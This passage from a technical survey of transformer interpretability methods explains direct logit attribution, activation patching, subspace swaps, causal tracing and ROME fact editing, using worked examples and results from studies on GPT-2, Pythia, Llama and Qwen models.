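A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its share splits further in the same way:

```
share(head, p) = weight(p) × [ u(answer) − u(rival) ] · [ W_O × value(p) ] / s
```

where weight(p) is the head's attention to position p and W_O is its output matrix. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, added up such terms over all heads and layers to explain grammatical choices. In one sentence where GPT-2 Small had to prefer "has" to "have", their method traced the preference to "report", the noun that the verb must agree with.

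By the middle layers, the residual vector at each position also contains information from earlier words, so a position's contribution to a logit can't be credited entirely to the word at that position. Ferrando and colleagues correct for this by estimating what fraction of each vector comes from each input token. Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". If "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution is 5 + 1 = 6. The estimate treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors one layer below, which is a considerable simplification.

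They tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule picks out the word that should matter. With or without the correction, the method ranked that word higher than did methods based on gradients or on deleting words from the input. The corrected version did better than the uncorrected one when the word was far from the prediction. These results show that the method agrees with the grammatical rule, although a model could use some other cue to reach the right form.

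Later work builds on this decomposition. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums the terms over spans of the prompt to compare two sources of input, and ignores normalisation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the direction being scored, for example "verify" minus "assume", into learned features, so each layer's contribution is broken down by feature.

### Factual recall as a sum

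The best-known result from direct logit attribution concerns simple facts. Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and tested them mainly on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They kept only prompts where the correct answer had one of the ten highest logits, and it usually had the highest.

Attention heads can be sorted by which part of the prompt their contributions to the logits come from. In a subject head, the contribution from the subject ("The Colosseum") is on average more than ten times the contribution from the relation ("is in the country of"). In a relation head the reverse is true, and mixed heads fall in between. Subject heads add facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one adds "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation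 heads add a whole category, such as countries, largely regardless of the subject. The MLPs at the last position do much the same.

One mixed head, in layer 22, shows how two such contributions combine. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its shares were:

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | below 0.327 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
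| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The relation part is much larger but ranks "games" first. The subject part is small and favours "basketball" only slightly, but that is enough to decide the order. Chughtai and colleagues describe the whole model this way, with several separate contributions that each support the right answer and many wrong ones. Only the right answer gets support from all of them.

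Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These percentages leave out several components that lowered that logit, so they show how the positive contributions were divided, not the net result.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each of the four groups' direct path to the logits and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They report that removing any group does significant harm across the eight relations they tested, but the amount varies widely by relation. Removing the relation heads' direct path raised the loss by 710% for countries but only 11% for the main nutrient in a food, and removing the subject heads' direct path raised it by only 17% for sports.

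The contributions are less separate in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, a head that read only from "plays the sport of" still favoured the correct sport for each athlete. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. Facts about the athlete had evidently already moved to the relation tokens. The logits are still a sum, but two of the terms in that sum depend on the same earlier step. A relay and a set of additive contributions can therefore describe different parts of the same computation.

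Support from later work is mostly indirect. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the additive account as an established finding. Oskin made the closest later measurements, on ordinary text. He trained a 12-layer model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and measured how closely individual neurons and single dimensions of attention heads aligned with the direction that favours the predicted token. A typical contributor scored 0.07, where 1 means perfect alignment, and the sum of the contributors scored 0.45.

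Oskin concludes that no component selects the answer by itself, which fits the account of Chughtai and colleagues. But his units are far smaller than a head, so it's less surprising that each one is imprecise. He also leaves out the Pythia models because their attention and MLPs run in parallel, and his method assumes they run in sequence. His results extend the additive account to other text and models, but he doesn't retest it on facts.

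### Shares that later layers cancel

Direct logit attribution credits a component with everything it wrote, even if a later component removed it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four layers. To follow a head's output c through the network, they measured how much of it was present in the residual vector h at each later point:

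```
projection ratio = ( h · c ) / ( c · c )
```

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote the opposite of the first-layer head's output, removing a median of about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the values these six heads read, the ratio after the third layer was 0.91, so the six heads were reacting to what the first-layer head had written.

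This produces large shares that mostly cancel. Across 30 random texts, when the first head had a large share in the difference between the model's top two tokens, the erasing heads tended to have a large share with the opposite sign. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads' shares offset 61% of the first head's. The shares still add up to the correct total, but a reader who looks only at the largest ones would credit the first head with an effect that is mostly gone by the end.

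They then looked for prompts on which the method would be most misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head accounts for a substantial share of the preference for "bottom" over "top". Its share hardly changed when they fed it unrelated text, though the shares of four other important heads changed greatly. The first head pushes towards "bottom" regardless of the prompt, so it can't explain how the model reached this answer.

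Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head makes no direct contribution on these prompts. That seems too strong, since the head still makes a constant contribution, and the erasing heads offset only part of it. They chose the prompts to suit one head in one small model, so it remains unclear how often erasure is misleading in large models. They advise comparing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution averages out.

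### Credit for late layers

Direct logit attribution favours late layers because it leaves out indirect effects. Oskin checked how much this distorts the comparison between layers in his 12-layer model, where the later half received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed the prediction in 32% of cases, while removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed it in 29%. He reports that this pattern doesn't always hold in models trained by others, so it would be wrong to correct every attribution by a factor of two.

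One response, used in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, is to divide each component's contribution to the target logit among the earlier components whose output it read, in proportion to how much each contributed. The method repeats this until all the credit reaches the embeddings of the input tokens. Early layers then receive credit too, but dividing it proportionally is a convention. If two inputs matter only in combination, no division between them is uniquely correct, and only an intervention can show what happens when one is missing.

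### Dividing up the probability

Readers usually care about probabilities rather than logits, and equal contributions to a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and three successive layers each raise the answer's logit by 2 relative to the other's. The answer's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88, then 0.98 and finally 0.998, so the first layer adds 0.38 and the third adds less than 0.02.

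Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes dividing up the probability itself. For each pair of neighbouring layers in a chosen list, the method follows a straight line between their residual vectors and adds up the changes in the answer's probability along the way. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding at every point, so nothing has to be held fixed. The total change along any such line is simply the difference between its ends:

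```
credit(layer j) = P(answer) read at layer j − P(answer) read at layer j−1
```

The sum of the credits is exactly the final probability minus a baseline, for which Nguyen uses the average residual vector of the text.

P(answer) in this formula is the logit lens readout, so each layer's credit is the change in that readout across the layer, and it is only as meaningful as the readouts. If a middle layer stores the answer in a direction that the unembedding can't read, the credit goes to whichever later layer converts it into a readable form. The method divides the probability among layers but not among heads. A contribution's effect on probability depends on what came before it, so dividing credit among heads in the same layer would require putting them in an arbitrary order.

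Nguyen gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, with the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The last layer receives 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi". For the word "capital", layer 12 receives 0.96, but this credit covers everything the first twelve layers did, because 12 is the earliest layer chosen in this example. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing a layer with high credit lowers the probability more than removing one with low credit, but has not yet run the test.

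### What a large share says about responsibility

A large share shows that, in this run, the component's output at the last position strongly raised the answer's logit relative to this rival's. It does not show that the component computed the answer, because it may have copied a result from an earlier position, or that the prediction would fail without the component.

A component's share partly predicts the effect of removing it. In Oskin's model, removing a component credited with less than 5% of the push towards a token lowered that token's logit by about a third of a unit. The drop was about 0.8 for shares of 5 to 15% and more than 2 for shares above 15%. The correlation between share and drop was 0.60. But when he removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest shares all at once, the answer's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their shares. Oskin attributes the shortfall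 to compensation by the remaining components. The ranking of components by share is therefore more reliable than the sizes of the shares.

Percentages need care because contributions for and against an answer largely cancel. In the same model, the contributions against the predicted token were typically twenty times as large as the net result. Counting components until their shares reach 90% of that net result gives a median of 53. For the same predictions and shares, counting until they reach 90% of all contributions, regardless of sign, gives 23,971, about half the components in the model.

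Direct logit attribution also provides no natural cut-off for which components to count. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) used it to select the heads responsible for choosing mathematical operators in a transformer that fits equations to data. The selection was consistently larger than those found by replacing activations and checking the output, and the paper describes its cut-off as arbitrary.

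## Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching tests what a model would have predicted if its residual stream had held something else, which a component's share of a logit doesn't show. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the output changes. This measures the activation's total effect, so unlike direct logit attribution, it can detect the influence of earlier positions.

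### Replacing one vector

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ as little as possible, but lead to different answers. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use short logic problems like these:

```
clean:      A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is   →  True
corrupted:  A is True, B is True,  C = (¬A or ¬B). C is   →  False
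```

To patch from the clean run into the corrupted one, they take these steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its residual vectors.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt up to a chosen layer.
3. At one position, replace the residual vector with the saved one from the same layer and position.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the output.

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where a single vector can bring back the clean answer. A common way to score each patch is to see how much of the original logit difference (LD) it restores:

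```
LD       = logit(True) − logit(False)
recovery = ( LD patched − LD corrupted ) / ( LD clean − LD corrupted )
```

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 4/5, or 0.8. Chen and colleagues use the difference between the two probabilities instead.

In Qwen3-8B, the position where patching had the most effect moved toward the end of the prompt in deeper layers. In early layers it was the truth value that differed between the prompts, in middle layers the last token of the expression, and in late layers the last token of the prompt. The information seems to be relayed from each of these positions to the next.

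A blank area on such a map is harder to interpret, because a patch can only transfer information that differs between the prompts. When Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, patching the expression tokens had no effect. Those tokens came before the only word that differed, so their vectors were identical in both runs. The model could still have been using them. Chen and colleagues also kept only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly, which was 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B but 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. The maps therefore show only how the models work when they answer correctly.

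### What each direction of patching tests

Patching a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to bring back the answer, while patching a corrupted vector into a clean run tests whether the model needs the original. The two tests can give different results. If two positions hold redundant copies of a fact, restoring either copy brings back the answer, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged. If the answer requires a different fact from each position, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either removes it.

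A vector that passes the first test is sufficient only together with everything the two prompts share. In the second test, inserting the corrupted vector removes the right information but also adds wrong information, so the model may answer incorrectly where it would have answered correctly with a neutral replacement. Causal tracing, a well-known method for locating facts, corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt.

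Patching the generation position late in the network succeeds trivially. The model unembeds the final vector at this position, so replacing it always reproduces the other run's output. A few layers earlier, the vector usually contains most of the answer already, so a successful patch shows that the answer has reached this position but not where it came from.

At earlier positions, by contrast, a patch after the last layer can't affect the next token. The useful evidence is therefore at which layer patches start to affect the next token when made at the generation position, and at which layer they stop affecting it when made at earlier positions.

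### Adding days to a weekday

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, patched Llama-3.1-8B while it answered questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The model could work out the answer at an earlier position and copy it to the last one, or it could bring the two inputs to the last position and combine them there. To tell these apart, the prompts have to differ in both the day and the offset, the number of days to add. Suppose we patch the last position of "two days after Monday" into "four days after Thursday":

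| What the patch transfers | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Monday (Thursday + 4) |
| The offset | Saturday (Thursday + 2) |
| The input day | Friday (Monday + 4) |
| Both inputs, or the finished answer | Wednesday (Monday + 2) |

At layer 15, the patch transferred only the offset in 81% of cases, so the model added the other prompt's number to the original prompt's day. If the model had been copying a finished answer, the patch would have transferred either the whole answer or nothing. The last position must therefore have received the offset before the model had computed the answer.

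Feucht and colleagues illustrate this test by patching "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". The example is ambiguous because the answer is Saturday whether the patch transfers the offset or the day. About one in seven random pairs has this problem, which is far too few to explain the 81%.

The day reaches the last position after the offset does. Patching the day's own token stops working at around layer 17, so Feucht and colleagues infer that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. They couldn't isolate the day there by replacing whole vectors, because that replaced the offset too. From about layer 18, a patch at the last position transfers the whole answer.

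To separate the inputs, they used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions so that swapping only the part of the vector along them changes one chosen ingredient:

```
h_new = h_target + R × ( Rᵀ × h_source − Rᵀ × h_target )
```

The columns of R are the learned directions, 8 of them for weekdays in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Training adjusts R and leaves the model unchanged. On new pairs at layer 18, the swaps had the intended effect this often:

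| Task | First input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Hours of the day | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, swapping the inputs worked much less well, which suggests that the MLP combines them. Just 28 of the MLP's 14,336 neurons account for much of its contribution. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only those 28 in that MLP left it at 86%. For weekdays with offsets up to seven, however, accuracy without them was still 41%, well above the chance level of 14%, so some other part of the model must also contribute.

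The "answer" at layer 18 is not yet a weekday or a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched the learned directions from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8. It sometimes gave 114 but never named a month. When they patched in the opposite direction, from "6+8=" into a months prompt, the model produced "February".

Later layers therefore have to convert 14 into February, and this is often where the model fails. It answered every months prompt correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a higher sum. Even when the model answered incorrectly, the patch into addition revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. A patch can therefore transfer an answer before the model has converted it to its final form. This account fits weekdays less well. The model's numbering there seems to be shifted by four, and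 Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand why.

### Counting down to the end of a sentence

In the weekday task, the model brings both inputs to the last position and combines them once. In other tasks, the information stays at an earlier token, and the model reads it again for each new word. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

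One experiment paired a prompt for a shorter sentence with a prompt for a longer one that ended in the same word, such as "telescope". If the lengths are 8 and 12, the model writes the first seven words of the longer sentence, and a vector from the shorter prompt is then patched in. If the logit for "telescope" goes up, the patch has made the model more likely to end the sentence after eight words.

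Patches at the "-word" token in "10-word" began to work at around layer 4, so the length had reached that token by then. After layer 18, less than a quarter of the way through the 80-layer model, the effect fell almost to zero. The vector may still have contained the length, but later layers were no longer using it from that token.

Dunefsky and colleagues then looked for the heads in layer 18 that read it. Only three wrote a noticeable amount based on the "-word" token. One wrote most near the start of the sentence, another from the middle, and the third at the end, and together they wrote most just before the target length. This evidence is weaker than the patching result because it comes from measuring the size of the heads' outputs rather than altering them.

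The model can also infer a length that the prompt never states. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model ended the third string at about the shorter length. The activations at the closing marks were therefore enough to set the length, although the marks contain no number.

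### A token that holds a request, then a pointer

Patching can also distinguish successive contents at one position, provided that each would lead to a different answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed such a task for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. An image shows four panels in a row, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs use the same shapes in different orders, ask about different shapes and contain entirely different letters. What a patch transfers determines which letter the model gives:

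| What the patch transfers | Letter that the patched run gives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Its own correct letter |
| The request, such as "star" | The letter in the star in its own image |
| A pointer, such as "third panel" | The letter in the third panel of its own image |
| The finished answer | The other image's letter |

The shape's name in the question is the only text token that differs between the runs, so before the first layer its vector holds only which shape the question asks about. By layers 16 to 20, it also carries a pointer to the right panel, though patching the whole vector transfers this pointer only weakly. This is probably because the heads that compute the pointer lie in layers 15 to 21, so a patch between them transfers a partly computed pointer, and the remaining heads then attend to the image in the run receiving the patch. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the outputs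 of 16 such heads together, the model followed the pointer from the source run in 86% of cases.

At the colon where the model gives its answer, patches did almost nothing up to layer 20. Patches at layers 23 to 29 transferred the pointer, and from layer 30 of 36 they reproduced the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases. Testing only whether the patch changed the answer would not have distinguished layers 23 to 29 from layers 30 to 35. After a patch at layer 25, the answer depends on the image in the patched run, so the vector there can't yet contain the finished letter.

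Sixteen heads at the colon collect the pointer from more than one earlier token. Patching everything these heads read transferred the pointer in 87.5% of cases. Patching only what they read from the shape's name transferred it in 47%, and patching only what they read from the question mark after the name transferred it in 10%.

The model can also read the letter in more than one way. Gandikota and colleagues found that 32 heads at the colon are sufficient to read it, which they do by following the pointer back to the image. Blocking these heads' attention to the image still left 88% of answers correct, because tokens between the shape's name and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% correct.

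When several panels contain the requested shape, the model lists their letters, and a single comma carries the information about its progress through the list. One test patched the comma's vector from a run that had written two letters into the colon of a run that had written none. The result depended on the layer. At layers 13 to 18, the model usually skipped two answers, as if the vector held a count. At layer 20, it continued from the panel after the last one the two-letter run had used, in 98% of cases. In a similar test with one letter written, patches at layers 22 to 28 transferred the location of the next answer, and patches from layer 30 transferred its letter. A claim that the comma "tracks progress" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and what the comma's vector holds there.

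### Planned rhymes and swapped boxes

The information that determines a word can be present several tokens before the model writes it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model's line ended in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit". Adding a feature for "green" instead made it write a different line that ended in "green".

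These experiments edited features directly instead of swapping vectors between prompts, but they test something similar. Editing features at the line break is enough to change a word much later in the text. This does not show that the plan exists only at the line break, since the model may copy it to later positions as it generates text.

The work is divided differently in entity tracking. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a task in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to say what Box R contains. The model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original record and apply the swap only when it answers.

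Patching in Gemma and Llama models supports the second account. Information about the object moved directly from the word "sock" in the original description to the last position. If the models had updated their record, we would expect information about the sock to reach the answer through the updated box. Information about the boxes instead passed through the sentence about the swap and then the question. Patches at the colon before the answer also had a stronger effect than patches at the end of the swap sentence, which suggests that the models apply the swap mainly when they answer.

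Oh and Demberg then replaced only the attention patterns of certain heads with those from another prompt. In Gemma2-9B, this made one group of heads direct retrieval to the rabbit's original position, and the logit for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control, the other prompt had an egg in place of the sock but required the model to attend to the same position. The logit for "egg" rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a position and don't carry the object's name.

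Keeping only 38 of the model's 672 heads gave 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The answer therefore depends on at least two positions: the original mention of the object and the last position, where the model selects which mention to use.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the information that determines the answer can also be in the reasoning text. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that altering activations at key reasoning tokens could flip the final answer in small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that useful computation can be spread across a span of uninformative tokens, and that no single position is sufficient.

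### When a patch opens an unused pathway

Replacing a whole residual vector inserts a value that the model produced in another run. Swapping only some directions, as in the weekday experiments, combines two vectors into one that the model may never produce by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use the swapped information.

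Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the prompt, but later layers ignore it. They would respond to the second, but it is 0 for every prompt. Neither number affects the answer in ordinary runs. Now swap along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two:

```
source = (1, 0)      target = (−1, 0)      R = (1, 1) / √2

Rᵀ × source − Rᵀ × target  =  √2
h_new  =  (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1) / √2  =  (0, 1)
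```

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The swap has used the difference in x to activate y, a pathway that is otherwise inactive on these prompts. Replacing the whole vector would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. A method that searches for directions that change the output can find this diagonal direction, which would also pass a test on new prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Swapping one direction inside an MLP changed the model's preference far more than replacing all of that MLP's activations did. They advise removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeating the swap. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction probably doesn't carry the information when the model runs normally.

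In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and correct. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger has a stake in the method, since he helped develop distributed alignment search and is a senior contributor to the weekday study.

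The reply weakens the claim that any direction of this kind is misleading, but the worked example still shows that a successful swap doesn't prove the model normally uses the direction. Some of Feucht and colleagues' results are more exposed to this risk than others. Whole-vector patches independently show that the offset reaches the last position at layer 15 and that the answer is available there by about layer 18. Removing the 28 neurons that write most strongly along the learned answer directions also damages performance, which suggests that the model uses those directions. The claim that the input day occupies its own directions at the last position has less support, because only the learned swaps could separate the day from the offset.

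## Editing weights and adding vectors at a chosen layer

Patching transfers an activation that the model produced in another run. Researchers can also write something new into the network, by changing a layer's weights or adding a vector to the residual stream, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. If changing one layer makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, that layer may still not be where the model stored the tower's location. The best-known work on where models store facts used this kind of evidence, which later experiments showed to be weak.

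### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which uses noise in place of a second prompt. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise has three times the spread of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer. They then patched activations from the clean run into the noisy run, one at a time, and measured how much of the damage each repaired:

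```
damage         = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, noisy run)
tracing effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)
```

Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the damage averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoration worked best at the last position in the last layers, where patching succeeds trivially, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single residual vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points.

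The MLPs seemed to contribute more than attention at the subject. Restoring MLP outputs there returned up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also restored a residual vector while holding the later MLPs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring it at higher layers still did. Recovering the fact from the early vectors evidently requires the middle MLPs.

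Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs take in a vector identifying the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, which attention later copies to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. Their hypothesis therefore assigns facts to a type of component, a range of layers and a token, but not to a particular layer.

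### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Causal tracing concerns activations, while the storage hypothesis is about weights. To test it, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key, k, and the MLP's output is the value, v. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) ROME changes W so that the subject's key returns a new value:

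```
new W = W + Λ × (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ
Λ     = ( v − W k ) / ( (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ k )
```

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys normally vary and helps to limit the effect on other facts. For a small example, let C be the identity matrix:

```
W     = | 2  0 |     k = (1, 0)     W k = (2, 0)     wanted: v = (0, 5)
        | 0  3 |

new W = | 0  0 |     new W × (1, 0) = (0, 5)
        | 5  3 |     new W × (0, 1) = (0, 3), the same as before
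```

The edit leaves the values for keys perpendicular to k unchanged but applies part of the change to keys that resemble k, so editing a fact about the Space Needle could affect facts about other towers.

ROME searches for the new value v, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" after all the later layers process it, and penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The search can succeed at any layer where some vector makes the later layers produce the new answer, even if that layer doesn't store the old fact.

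Meng and colleagues tested edits to GPT-2 XL using 7,500 false statements. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on 100% of the edited prompts, after rounding, and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Across the layers and tokens they tried, edits generalised best at the subject's last token in layer 18, close to layer 15, where the trace peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

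### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) could complete correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at the layers where that fact's trace is strong.

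For each layer they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together and recorded the effect at the most responsive token. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible. Regressions then estimated how much of the variation in success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both:

| Predictor | Variance explained, edited prompt | Variance explained, paraphrases |
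|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

Adding the tracing effect to the edited layer as a predictor explained a further 0.1 percentage points of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

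The figures for the edited prompt exaggerate the contrast. On average, edits at every tested layer except the last raised the new answer's probability by more than 96% of the possible amount. The 94.7% explained by the choice of layer therefore probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. Paraphrases are a fairer test because the choice of layer explains much less there, but the tracing effect still added only 2.4 points.

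The high success rates are evidence against choosing a layer by its trace. Many facts had their strongest trace in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed nearly all of them. To test whether this happens because each fact is spread across so many layers that any edit reaches part of it, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points.

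They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the true one, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the answer it had given in the noisy run. In the version most like tracing, the edit had to make the model produce the true answer despite noise on the subject. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on the weights in five layers for this version, the tracing effect added 3.2 points, its largest contribution across all the tasks and four editing methods.

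### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing which activations carry a fact during a run is a different problem from finding where an edit would best alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates over many others, and summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose ten MLPs each add 1 to the signal for Seattle that later heads read from the subject token. An edit to an eleventh MLP, which had stored nothing about the Space Needle, adds 15 to the signal for Paris. The signal for Paris is now larger by 5, although the ten contributions to Seattle are unchanged. Editing would therefore succeed at an MLP outside the ten that tracing would correctly credit for Seattle.

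This fits part of the original hypothesis. If any middle layer could hold any fact, edits should work throughout the middle layers, whatever an individual trace looks like. But the hypothesis doesn't predict success at layer 1 or layer 21 of 28. Hase and colleagues are cautious about their explanation because arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited evidence that exchanging layers changes little.

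An edit may also activate an unused pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found for patching. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* they show that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style change to the weights, so such a change can succeed even when the edited weights don't contain the fact. They propose this as an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues, but they don't show how many successful edits work this way.

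Tracing was more useful for identifying the token. Hase and colleagues defend it on this point because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, though they say a comparison for each fact would be stronger evidence. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules such as formulas in GPT-J and three newer models, and restoration also had the strongest effect at the last subject token in all four.

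### Does tracing help to choose a layer?

The same study of rules found that the layers with the strongest traces depend on how a prompt expresses the rule. In GPT-J, these were layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and layers 13 to 15 for individual instances. The study therefore edits separate groups of layers for different forms of the same rule.

Even rewording the prompt can move the peak to a different layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a handful of examples, but if the peak marked where a fact is stored, it shouldn't depend on how the prompt is worded.

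Some newer comparisons are more favorable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the average tracing effect and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. The 0.98 correlation compares layers rather than individual facts, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

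*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, a model that takes images and text. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers and 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing. The gap was larger on a finer-grained test of generalisation, where the traced layers scored 75.0% and the last three scored 70.9%. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the score on that test to 76.3%, but lowered the score on the ordinary generalisation test by about two points. Tracing can therefore be a reasonable way to pick a layer, even if many other layers would also work.

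Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, traces each model separately to select a block of adjacent layers. In Qwen3, training the model to follow instructions moved the strongest layer from 8 to 14, so a layer chosen for one version of a model may not suit another.

### Vectors that make the model perform a task

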